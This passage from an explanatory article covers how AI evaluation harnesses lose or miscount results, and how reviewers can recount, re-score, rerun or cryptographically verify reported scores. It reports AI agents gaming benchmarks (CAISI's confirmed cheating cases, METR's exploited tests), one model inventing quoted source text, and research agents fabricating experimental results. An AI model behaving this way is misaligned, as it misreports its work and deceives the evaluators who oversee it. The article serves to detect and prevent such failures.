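      block if scored + unscored ≠ outputs
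      block if outputs + errors + never started ≠ planned items
      block if scored / planned items < threshold
  block if any planted control gave the wrong result
  otherwise publish the score, the counts and the rule
```

The table shows the record for an invented test in which an agent looks up five values in product documents. The answer check flags a lookup if the value is wrong, and the tool check flags it if the agent never opened the document.

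| Item | Output in storage | Answer check | Tool check | Reason for missing verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete | Ran without firing | Fired | |
| 2 | Complete | Fired | Ran without firing | |
| 3 | Complete | Did not run | Ran without firing | Grader unavailable |
| 4 | Partial | Did not run | Did not run | Connection lost |
| 5 | None | Did not run | Did not run | Never started |

### After the run

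In the answer check, two of the five items are scored, one is unscored, one errored and one never started. Coverage is therefore 40%, below the 95% threshold, so the harness blocks the result. Correct-over-valid is 1/2, correct-over-total is 1/4 because the agent attempted four items, and a complete run could have scored anywhere from 1/5 to 4/5. The tool check has 60% coverage. It shows that the agent never opened the document for item 1, which casts doubt on the run's only correct answer.

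The harness compares its records with the files in storage because totals calculated from a single list always agree with each other, even if the list is wrong. If the harness crashes after saving an output but before scoring it, its record still lists the item as "never started", but storage holds a complete output. The totals then differ, and the harness blocks the result.

Jeon's gate fails if even one check is missing. That is reasonable for ten checks, but few evaluations with thousands of items would pass. A threshold for missing results is more practical for ordinary items, but every planted control should have to run.

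### Problems reported in 57 harnesses

The study by Zhao and colleagues, published in May 2026, gives the broadest evidence on what goes wrong in existing harnesses. They studied 57 harnesses, 45 from a community list of machine-learning tools and 12 from keyword searches on GitHub. Each had to have at least 500 stars (a rough measure of popularity) and recent activity. Two researchers independently sorted the operations described in each harness's documentation into categories they developed as they went, a method called open card sorting. They found no new categories after the 51st harness.

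The resulting workflow has five stages: provisioning (installing the software and arranging access), specification (choosing the model, data, reference answers and graders), execution, assessment (scoring) and reporting. These contain nine steps and 34 ways of carrying them out.

Zhao and colleagues then collected 19,638 bug reports, feature requests and questions from the harnesses' GitHub pages. They labelled 377 by hand and used these to calibrate a language model that labelled the rest. Of the total, 16,560 were about running evaluations. Of these, 41.4% arose in the specification stage, often because a model's interface or a dataset had changed.

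Code that ran but calculated the wrong result caused 8.3% of the problems overall and 25.9% of those at the assessment stage. Another 22.5% at that stage came from missing validation, where the harness accepted invalid inputs, outputs or states. The 8.3% is probably an underestimate, because users can report only the errors they notice, and a wrong score usually looks like any other score. Each report also counts equally in these figures, regardless of how serious the problem was.

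Some of the scoring errors were large. LM Eval, a widely used harness, gave Llama 3.1 8B nearly perfect scores on all of one benchmark's summarisation tasks, and a user found the error only by comparing the scores with published results. In another test, LM Eval used a fixed list of positions to identify "unknown" answers, so it misclassified more than 8,000 answers when someone ran it on a dataset with a different layout.

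Hugging Face's Evaluate library had a wrong formula for *intersection over union*, which measures how well a model has outlined an object in an image. If TP is the number of pixels the model marked correctly, FP the number it marked wrongly and FN the number it missed, the measure is

TP / (TP + FP + FN).

The library left out false positives (FP), so it calculated recall, the share of the object that the model found. If a model marks 80 of an object's 100 pixels and 60 pixels outside it, the correct score is 80/160, or 50%, but the library would report 80/100, or 80%. A model that marked the entire image would score 100%.

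Few harnesses would help a user notice such errors. Only 22.8% estimate the uncertainty of a score, and 8.8% alert the user when a score drops from one run to the next. The run record described above would not reveal the wrong formula either.

### Planted controls

A planted control is an extra item whose correct verdict the evaluator already knows. For this item, the harness replaces the model's output with a prepared text and puts it through the same storage, extraction and scoring as every other output. Controls do not count towards the model's score.

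A reference solution must pass, which tests whether the harness loses correct answers. It should use the format that models use. OpenSOC-AI's strict parser rejects "Threat Type", and a control that writes "THREAT_TYPE" would not have revealed this. A known wrong answer must fail, and it needs to be wrong in a plausible way. The faulty formula above correctly gives 100% to a perfect outline and 0% to an empty one, like a null agent's, and its fault shows only when an outline is too large.

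Zhao and colleagues recommend two further tests for scoring code. One checks a relation that must always hold, for example that marking extra pixels outside the object never raises the score. The other runs an independent implementation of the same measure on the same outputs and compares the results.

Testing a scorer on one wrong answer gives only weak evidence about it. By the earlier formula for a result of zero, a scorer has to reject 59 out of 59 wrong answers before an evaluator can conclude, with 95% confidence, that it accepts fewer than 5% of them. That conclusion applies only to wrong answers like the ones in the sample.

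Evaluators can test the bookkeeping by injecting faults. They can cut the connection on one item, return an unreadable grader reply on another, and confirm that both are recorded as "did not run" with the right reason. One test should make every check fail to run, to catch the vacuous passes described earlier. Jeon wrote 11 tests for the repaired gate, and six of them failed when run on the old code.

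Reading the code is a poor substitute for such tests. Jeon later found the same fault in a personal tool that scanned files for identifying terms. If the tool skipped the only file, it found no terms and reported a pass. Jeon had read the code several times while changing other parts of it, but found the fault only by running it.

Controls can also miss a check that barely works. After the repair, Jeon's gate confirmed that every detector ran, but it did not block the release if a detector failed to find its fault. Separate work showed that one detector was firing by a margin of only 0.000177 percentage points. Recording the margin as well as the verdict would have given a warning.

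### When tests run code without checking it

A set of controls can run every line of a harness and still leave parts of it untested, because code can run without affecting anything that the controls check. Software engineers have long had the same problem with *code coverage*, the share of a program that its tests execute.

Schuler and Zeller (2011), in *Assessing Oracle Quality with Checked Coverage*, proposed a stricter measure. Their method traces each value that a test compares with an expected result back through the run to every statement that influenced it. *Checked coverage* is the share of the program's executable statements found this way. In one of their examples, a test calls a parser on many inputs and ignores what it returns. The test executes 83% of the parser's statements, but its checked coverage is 0%.

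Across seven open-source Java projects, Schuler and Zeller found that code coverage averaged 67% and checked coverage averaged 43%. Some of the difference comes from the tracing tool, which could not follow one project's direct use of memory. When they removed three quarters of the checks from the tests, checked coverage fell by 23% on average. The *mutation score*, the share of deliberately planted errors that the tests catch, fell by 14%.

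Checked coverage can still overstate how thoroughly a program's output is checked. Adding one check that the parser returned something raised its checked coverage from 0% to 65%, although a parser that returned nonsense would still have passed.

Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016), in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, took the more direct approach of removing the entire body of a method (a named block of code) and rerunning the tests. If no test failed, they called the method *pseudo-tested*. In their example, a program starts at 0, adds 6 and checks whether the total is even. The test executes all the code, but it would still pass if the adding method did nothing, because 0 is also even.

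In a study of 14 open-source projects, Niedermayr and colleagues judged the share of pseudo-tested methods acceptable for unit tests, which examine one small part of a program, but not for system tests, which run much of the program and check the end result. Running a small benchmark to see whether a harness produces a plausible percentage is a system test, so it is weak evidence that each part works. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) cites a study of 19 projects in which the median share of pseudo-tested methods was 10.1%. Descartes, an open-source tool described in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (2018), searches Java programs for such methods.

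A recent comparison supports removing or changing code over tracing its influence. In *Covered Is Not Checked*, Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026) reversed individual yes-or-no decisions in 11 Java projects. For 18% of the outcomes that the tests covered, the reversal made no test fail. The share was 19% among outcomes that the tracing method counted as checked. Of the 22 undetected changes they examined, half called for a new test input rather than a stricter check, and about a third made no difference to the program's results.

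An evaluator can apply this method to a harness by breaking one part at a time and rerunning the controls. If the evaluator makes the extractor always return "A", at least one control should give the wrong result. That won't happen if A is the right answer to every control, just as the test with 0 and 6 could not detect the missing addition, so the set of controls needs to include several different correct answers. The evaluator can also make the comparison always return "correct", or remove the error-handling code, and check that at least one control gives the wrong result.

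### Logging each tool call

*Fidelity Is Not Enough*, an August 2026 study of agents that skipped steps when reading datasheets, tested agents on 25 claims from the datasheets of three electronic components. It relies on a harness that logs every tool call with its inputs, outputs and timing. During development, the open-weight model Qwen got a pass on every claim without calling a tool. The harness had set the server to force the final answer into a fixed format, and on that server the setting also blocked the token that starts a tool call. Qwen filled in the correct values and invented the source text it was supposed to quote. A person reading a log discovered this.

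The researchers then wrote two rules to check the log of each run with a correct answer. One flags a run if the agent never used a tool to navigate the datasheet. The other flags a run if the agent navigated the datasheet but never used text search or table extraction, the tools it would need for a second look.

To test the rules, the researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on each claim twice, once without the navigation tools and once without the tools for a second look, and set the answer to a correct one. Scoring the answers alone flagged none of these 50 runs, while the rules flagged all 50. As the researchers acknowledge, the test's design guaranteed the perfect result, because the rules look for missing calls to particular tools and the test made those calls impossible. The result confirms that the logging works, which is what injecting a fault should do, but it gives no estimate of how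 many real lapses the rules would catch.

The rules flagged none of the 207 ordinary runs with correct answers. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate would be 1.4%. Because they are repeated runs on only 25 claims, the researchers also give a more cautious limit of about 11% per claim. Every run used a tool for a second look at least once, and five times on average, so the second rule fires only when an agent skips that step entirely.

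An agent can also call the right tools and read the wrong material. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* reports another 100 runs in which the tools appeared to work but returned either nothing or text from a different datasheet. Only eight runs produced an answer, and all eight were wrong. In six of them, the agent faithfully reported what the wrong datasheet said. Neither rule is designed to detect this, because the agents did call their tools. A benchmark would mark the answers wrong, but a company using the agent has no answer key to check them against.

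The researchers send flagged runs to a person instead of rejecting them automatically. The tool check in the five-item example should do the same, since a missing call is a reason to read the transcript but doesn't prove that the answer is worthless.

### What a complete record costs

Text is cheap to store. If 10,000 items have four attempts each, and each attempt produces 20,000 tokens at about four bytes per token, the outputs take up 3.2 gigabytes. Agents that save screenshots or copies of their working files need far more space. An evaluator can keep the screenshots and file copies for a limited time, as long as they record when the files were deleted.

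Privacy is harder to protect, because outputs may repeat personal data from the prompts or from files that an agent opened. Deleting a log later may not remove every copy. Jeon once removed a list of identifying terms from an online code repository, but the list remained in the repository's history, so Jeon had to delete the repository and create a new one. Backups, search indexes and other people's downloads can also preserve deleted data, so it is safer to decide before the run who may see the raw outputs.

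Publishing the outputs can also spoil the benchmark. A log usually contains the questions and often the reference answers, which later models may encounter in training or find online. An evaluator can instead publish the verdicts, reasons and counts for each item and give reviewers restricted access to the text. Publishing a hash of each output would let reviewers confirm that it hasn't changed since. For short answers, the harness must add a secret random string before hashing, or anyone could hash "A", "B", "C" and "D" to see which matches.

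Stopping at the first error, as Inspect does by default, prevents gaps but can also waste hours of work when the fault is temporary. If each item has a 0.1% chance of a connection error, a run of 1,000 items has only a 37% chance of finishing without one. With one retry per item, the chance of finishing rises to 99.9% if the errors are independent. As shown earlier, retries can also inflate a score, so the harness should retry automatically only when the failure clearly had nothing to do with the model's work, and it should record the failed attempt.

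UK AISI's documentation says a run can tolerate a set number of errors or continue regardless, instead of stopping at the first one. The coverage threshold is a reasonable basis for setting that number. With 1,000 items and a threshold of 95%, the harness can continue through 50 missing verdicts and stop at the 51st, because the result could no longer qualify for publication without retries. On SecEval, where all of GPT-5.4's requests failed, this rule would have stopped the run after 110 requests if the harness had recorded the failures as errors.

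The harness also has to keep a record of blocked runs. If an evaluator discards them and reruns the evaluation until it passes the threshold, the published run could be one in which the model happened to avoid its worst failures, and the published coverage would not reveal the discarded runs.

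## Checking a reported run after the fact

A reviewer who took no part in a run can check only what the evaluators kept and agreed to share. The table lists five methods, starting with the one that needs the least access.

| What the reviewer has | Method | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict for each item | Recount | Whether the score follows from the verdicts |
| Saved outputs and the answer key | Re-score | Whether the verdicts follow from the outputs |
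| Full transcripts | Read | How the model arrived at its answers |
| The model and the harness | Rerun a sample | Whether the procedure gives similar results again |
| A cryptographic or hardware proof | Verify | Whether a particular model and program produced the result |

The last method works only if the evaluators prepared for it before the run.

### Recounting published verdicts

Even when a report gives only a percentage, readers can check whether it fits the number of items in the benchmark. On a benchmark of 200 items, the percentage answered correctly is always a multiple of 0.5%. If the evaluators report 70.3%, they must have used another denominator (128 out of 182, for instance), averaged several attempts or given partial credit.

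With a verdict for each item, a reviewer can calculate the score under both denominators and count the missing items. Comparing models item by item is harder because evaluators publish results in many incompatible formats. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) propose a shared format, and they have built a public database around it. By May 2026 the database held results converted from 31 formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

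Each record lists who ran the evaluation, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the generation settings, and what the score means. An optional second file has one line per item, with the prompt, the output, the extracted answer, the score and any error. The record omits any unknown setting rather than listing a default. Nobody can edit an accepted record. To correct a mistake, a contributor adds a new record, and the old one stays, with a pointer to the new one.

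The database also shows how little evaluators usually report. Averaged over the 31 formats, only 23% of entries give the token limit and 23% give the temperature, which controls randomness. Such gaps make conflicting scores hard to explain. Different evaluators reported scores of 63.7% and 48.8% for the model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a knowledge test, because they used different harnesses. The shared format records both results with the harness used for each.

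### Re-scoring saved outputs

A reviewer who has the raw outputs can run a second extractor or scorer on them, as Berriche and colleagues did in their cybersecurity audit. The outputs can also reveal faults in the benchmark.

In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) audited MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. MMStar's developers had removed questions that a model could answer without seeing the image. The audit used saved answers from three vision-language models and one new run of each model with the images removed.

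On 303 questions (20.2%), the three models together were exactly as accurate without the image as with it. To estimate how many of these ties were coincidences, the auditors shuffled the results of the text-only runs among the questions 999 times and counted the ties each time. On average, 17.0% of questions tied, 3.2 percentage points less than in the real data, and no shuffle produced as many ties as the real data. All three models were wrong both times on 164 of the 303 questions, which makes the ties less suspicious. Every model was right without the image on only 26.

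The auditors also looked for errors in the answer key by listing questions on which every readable answer was the same option and the key gave a different one. They found 134. An earlier version of their program had found only 12 because it replaced some of the models' answers with the key's. The replaced answers always matched the key, so the program hid 91% of the conflicts. Every item still had an answer and a verdict, so counting them would not have revealed the bug. The auditors could repair it because they still had the models' original answers.

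The 134 conflicts are candidates for review, and many may be errors by the models rather than in the answer key. When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% after shuffling. Berriche and colleagues used a similar method on their cybersecurity benchmarks. An automated checker with web search examined 998 questions on which most models disagreed with the key and confirmed an error in the key for 238 (23.8%). MMStar's list may contain a higher share of key errors because it requires all the models to agree, but people would have to check the questions to find out.

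The choice of extractor mattered little here. Replacing the language model that read the answers with a simple search for option letters changed the figure from 20.2% to 19.8%. All the differences came from one model, GPT-5-nano, which answered about 10% of the questions in prose. But the method applies less widely than its name suggests. On HallusionBench, a set of yes-or-no questions, it did no better than chance at identifying which questions need the image.

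### Reading transcripts

Re-scoring takes the output as given, so a reviewer needs the transcript to see how the agent produced it. In late 2025, CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, searched the logs of its own past agent evaluations for cheating. A language model flagged suspicious runs, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating before CAISI counted it.

| Benchmark | Tasks | How the agent passed | Confirmed cases |
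|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3, o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Read a later, already repaired version of the code | o3: 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Satisfied the tests without a general repair | o4-mini: 5 |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | 15 | Caused the required effect without the intended vulnerability | Several models, no totals |

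In one CVE-Bench case, GPT-4o was supposed to send a request crafted to trap a server in an endless loop. It sent an endless stream of random data instead, which also took the server offline, and the scorer accepted the result.

The confirmed cases hardly affect the SWE-bench scores. Each model attempted each task once, so o4-mini's five cases account for one percentage point of its score. On Cybench, the number of attempts varied between models, so the counts alone don't show the effect on scores. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common than confirmed cases. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess Cybench's secret strings at least once, and none succeeded. A table of verdicts would list those guesses as ordinary failures.

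Confirming flagged cases by hand removes false alarms but doesn't find the cases the language model missed, as CAISI acknowledges. A reviewer can estimate how many it missed by reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts. Suppose someone reads 100 of o4-mini's unflagged SWE-bench transcripts and finds no cheating. By the earlier formula for a result of zero, up to 3% of the unflagged runs could still contain cheating, or about 15 runs, three times the number confirmed.

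Reading transcripts can change a result far more than it did for CAISI. In an evaluation cited in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. It lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after human reviewers found successes that came from exploiting the test.

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to state which of three claims a test supports: that a model can do something, that a safeguard withstands attack, or that one model outperforms another. Evaluators should also describe the tested system, the budget (including retries), and how they checked for exploits, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance. If refusals affected the results, they should report how many there were. OpenAI does not ask for overall coverage or item-level results, which an outsider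 would need to recount anything. The advice to disclose excluded successes is sound, even though OpenAI has an interest in how others test its models and recommends its own product, Codex, as the minimum setup for those tests.

### Rerunning a sample

Rerunning items can reveal faults that don't show in saved outputs. Batzner and colleagues reran three older open-weight models on 14 benchmarks and compared the results, item by item, with public records from HELM, a harness developed at Stanford.

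Pythia-6.9B had official scores of zero on a reasoning benchmark because all its saved outputs were empty. In the new run it produced text and got some answers right. Lower-level files from the original run showed that the model had generated answers then too, but each began with a newline, which was the stop sequence, so the harness trimmed it to an empty string before scoring. Re-scoring the published outputs would have given zero again.

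On another benchmark, where the task is to decide whether two product listings describe the same item, both runs had 1,000 questions with the same identification numbers, but no question appeared in both. A data-processing library had changed the order of its rows between versions, so the same random seed had selected different products. Batzner and colleagues noticed because they matched items by a hash of the question and its answer, rather than by number, which would have compared answers to different questions.

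Some disagreement between runs is only chance. If a model has probability p of getting each item right, independently in each run, two runs give the same verdict on a share

p² + (1 − p)²

of the items. For p = 0.04, this is 92%. Two runs that are each right on a random 4% of items therefore agree on 92% of verdicts, mostly because both are wrong. High agreement says little on a very hard test unless the accuracy is reported beside it. The observed agreement on WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge with random sampling switched on, was also about 92%, and Batzner and colleagues consider chance a sufficient explanation. The public record of that test kept one answer per question, although its settings called for five.

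A reviewer can also roughly check a reported score by rerunning a small random sample of items. If the reported score is 80% and the sample has 100 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, so the reviewer can't reliably detect an overstatement of less than about 8 points. Comparing the same items in both runs is more sensitive. If the provider has changed the model since the original run, a different result doesn't show that the reported score was wrong.

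### Zero-knowledge proofs

An outsider often can't rerun a test because the developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) secret. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove a statement without revealing the secret behind it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, use a type of proof that is short and quick to check. Their procedure has five steps:

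1. The developer converts the model into a circuit, a long list of arithmetic conditions that its calculations must satisfy. This produces one key for making proofs and another for checking them.
2. The developer runs the model on the test in the normal way and keeps each input and output.
3. For each pair, the developer generates a proof that the output follows from the input and from weights with a particular hash. The weights stay secret.
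4. The developer publishes the proofs together, or combines them into a single proof of the final score.
5. Later, a user who doubts that a service runs the tested model can ask for a proof of one of its answers. The hash of the weights must be the same.

The first four steps stop a developer from inventing outputs, and the fifth makes it risky to test one model and sell another. The main obstacle is the time and storage needed to make the proofs. For a small language model with 250,000 parameters, one proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes), and the key for making proofs took up 219 gigabytes. Checking the proof took less than three seconds.

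A language model also needs a separate proof for every token it generates. At 46 minutes per proof, a test of 1,000 questions would take 32 days with one-token answers and 44 years with 500-token answers. The developer can generate the proofs in parallel, which shortens the wait but not the total work. These figures are from 2024 and newer methods may be faster, but Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model by current standards, has 32,000 times as many parameters as the model used for these figures. The proof also uses rounded numbers, so the outputs it verifies match the original model's only approximately.

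### Audits inside secure hardware

Secure hardware offers a much cheaper kind of evidence, provided that everyone trusts its manufacturer. A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is a part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't read or alter while it runs. The chip can issue an *attestation*, a signed statement of which software the enclave has loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use it for evaluations:

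1. The auditor agrees the test code and data with a regulator.
2. An enclave starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software together with the key.
3. The developer and the auditor check the fingerprint. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. Neither can see what the other has sent.
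4. The enclave runs the test code on the model and produces a single result.
5. The chip signs a statement that links the result to hashes of the model, the code and the data, and the enclave posts it to a public log.

A service that also runs its model in an enclave can then prove to users that their answers come from the audited model.

Schnabl and colleagues tested this on Amazon's servers with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave had no GPU and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. They report that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but their prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens imply a ratio of about 48. The lower figure matches their run on an ordinary processor without an enclave.

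The attestation can prove that an audited model is a compressed version of the one in use, but the two can perform differently. On MMLU, the compressed model scored 51.4% in the enclave and the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on the GPU, although the GPU run also allowed longer inputs.

Newer hardware removes most of the slowdown from confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same B200 GPUs with protection on and off. Protection slowed language models by about 1–3% in well-configured systems with up to eight GPUs, and by 30–40% in poorly configured ones. As recently as April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described confidential computing as limited to a single GPU. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and the similar results they cite come from NVIDIA, which sells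 the chips, so an independent measurement would be valuable. They did not measure how long attestation takes, but *EnclaveX* (2026) reports about 1.2 seconds on a system with an H200 GPU, which is negligible for a test that runs for hours.

The protection interferes with evaluations that time GPU kernels. NVIDIA restricts the GPU's timers to keep programs from learning secrets through precise timing, and CUDA events can then return negative times. A harness that relies on CUDA events would therefore need another clock when it runs inside an enclave.

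Availability is now a bigger obstacle than speed. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey from September, none of the four AI vendors it examined offers NVIDIA's protection through its public interface. An evaluator could run only the harness in an enclave and call a vendor's model from there. The attestation would then cover what the harness sent and received, but not which model answered.

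*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of an attestation depends on the particular hardware, an up-to-date list of approved software and trust in the manufacturer. Researchers have broken several enclave designs. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on hardware from more than one manufacturer, which makes a result harder to forge but gives an attacker more places from which to steal the model.

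### A valid proof of a wrong score

If an evaluator ran FieldWorkArena's faulty scorer in an enclave, every agent that sent a message, even an empty one, would get 100%, and the chip would sign the result. The signature would be genuine, because it confirms which program ran, not whether that program scores correctly.

The audited MMLU score of 51.4% counts unreadable answers as wrong. Excluding them raises it to 57.4%. On 500 questions, these figures are consistent with 257 correct answers and 52 unreadable ones, so the true score could be anywhere from 51.4% to 61.8%, depending on how many of the unreadable answers were correct. An enclave could sign either percentage, and because it releases only one number, outsiders can't recalculate the score. The test code could also return the number of correct, wrong and unscored items, which would reveal almost nothing more about the model.

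Zero-knowledge proofs have the same trade-off. If the developer publishes a proof for every item, anyone can apply their own scorer to the proven outputs. If the developer combines the proofs to keep the outputs private, South and colleagues note that somebody has to audit the code that calculates the accuracy. In an attested audit whose test code only a regulator has seen, the public can tell from the hash that the scorer hasn't changed, but not whether it scores correctly. Someone still has to run the planted controls described earlier, and the enclave could include their results in the signed statement.

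### Runs that nobody reports

You can't tell from a complete record of one run how many other runs there were. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly. Its score will vary between runs with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 points. The best of ten runs will average about 75%. If the developer publishes only the best run, recounting, re-scoring and reading the outputs will find nothing wrong, because every output and verdict is genuine. A rerun would probably give a lower score, but a gap of 5 points could also occur by chance if the developer had run the evaluation only once.

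The best-known dispute over this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants that Meta tested there before releasing Llama 4. They argued that choosing among private results biases the published rankings. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the analysis and replied that it is not unfair for one developer to submit more models than another.

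The reply is about fairness between developers, which is separate from whether the winning score is too high. Testing many variants and releasing the best is ordinary product development, and the chosen model may be better than the rest, but part of its lead will usually be luck. New votes after the release can correct for that, while a single run on a fixed benchmark has no such correction.

Every Eval Ever gives each run its own identifier and keeps repeated runs separate, but this helps only if contributors submit every run. Attestable Audits could do more, because each enclave publishes its key to a log before it receives the model, and a key with no later result would suggest an abandoned run. If the test questions are public, the developer could still run the test outside the enclave first, so the log is most useful when the questions are secret.

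### Experiments that did not happen

Item-level records are also weak evidence when the system under test writes them. This is a growing problem with research agents, which design experiments, run code and write up the results. *MLR-Bench* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 201 research tasks based on workshops at machine-learning conferences. It reports that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of cases. That figure counts invented results together with those of faulty experiments, and it describes agents from 2025.

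An agent that invents an average could also invent 200 rows that produce it. Recounting the rows or re-scoring the outputs wouldn't expose this if the invented rows, outputs and verdicts are consistent with each other. The evidence has to come from something the agent can't write to, such as the harness's log of commands or the computing service's record of GPU use. If a paper reports three training runs of ten hours each and the whole job lasted 20 minutes on one GPU, the runs did not take place as described.

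When those records are missing, a reviewer can rerun the agent's code from an empty folder. The code may fail to run, or it may print numbers that were written into it rather than computed. If it produces the reported results from the original data, the experiment is at least repeatable, though the agent may never have run it before writing the paper.
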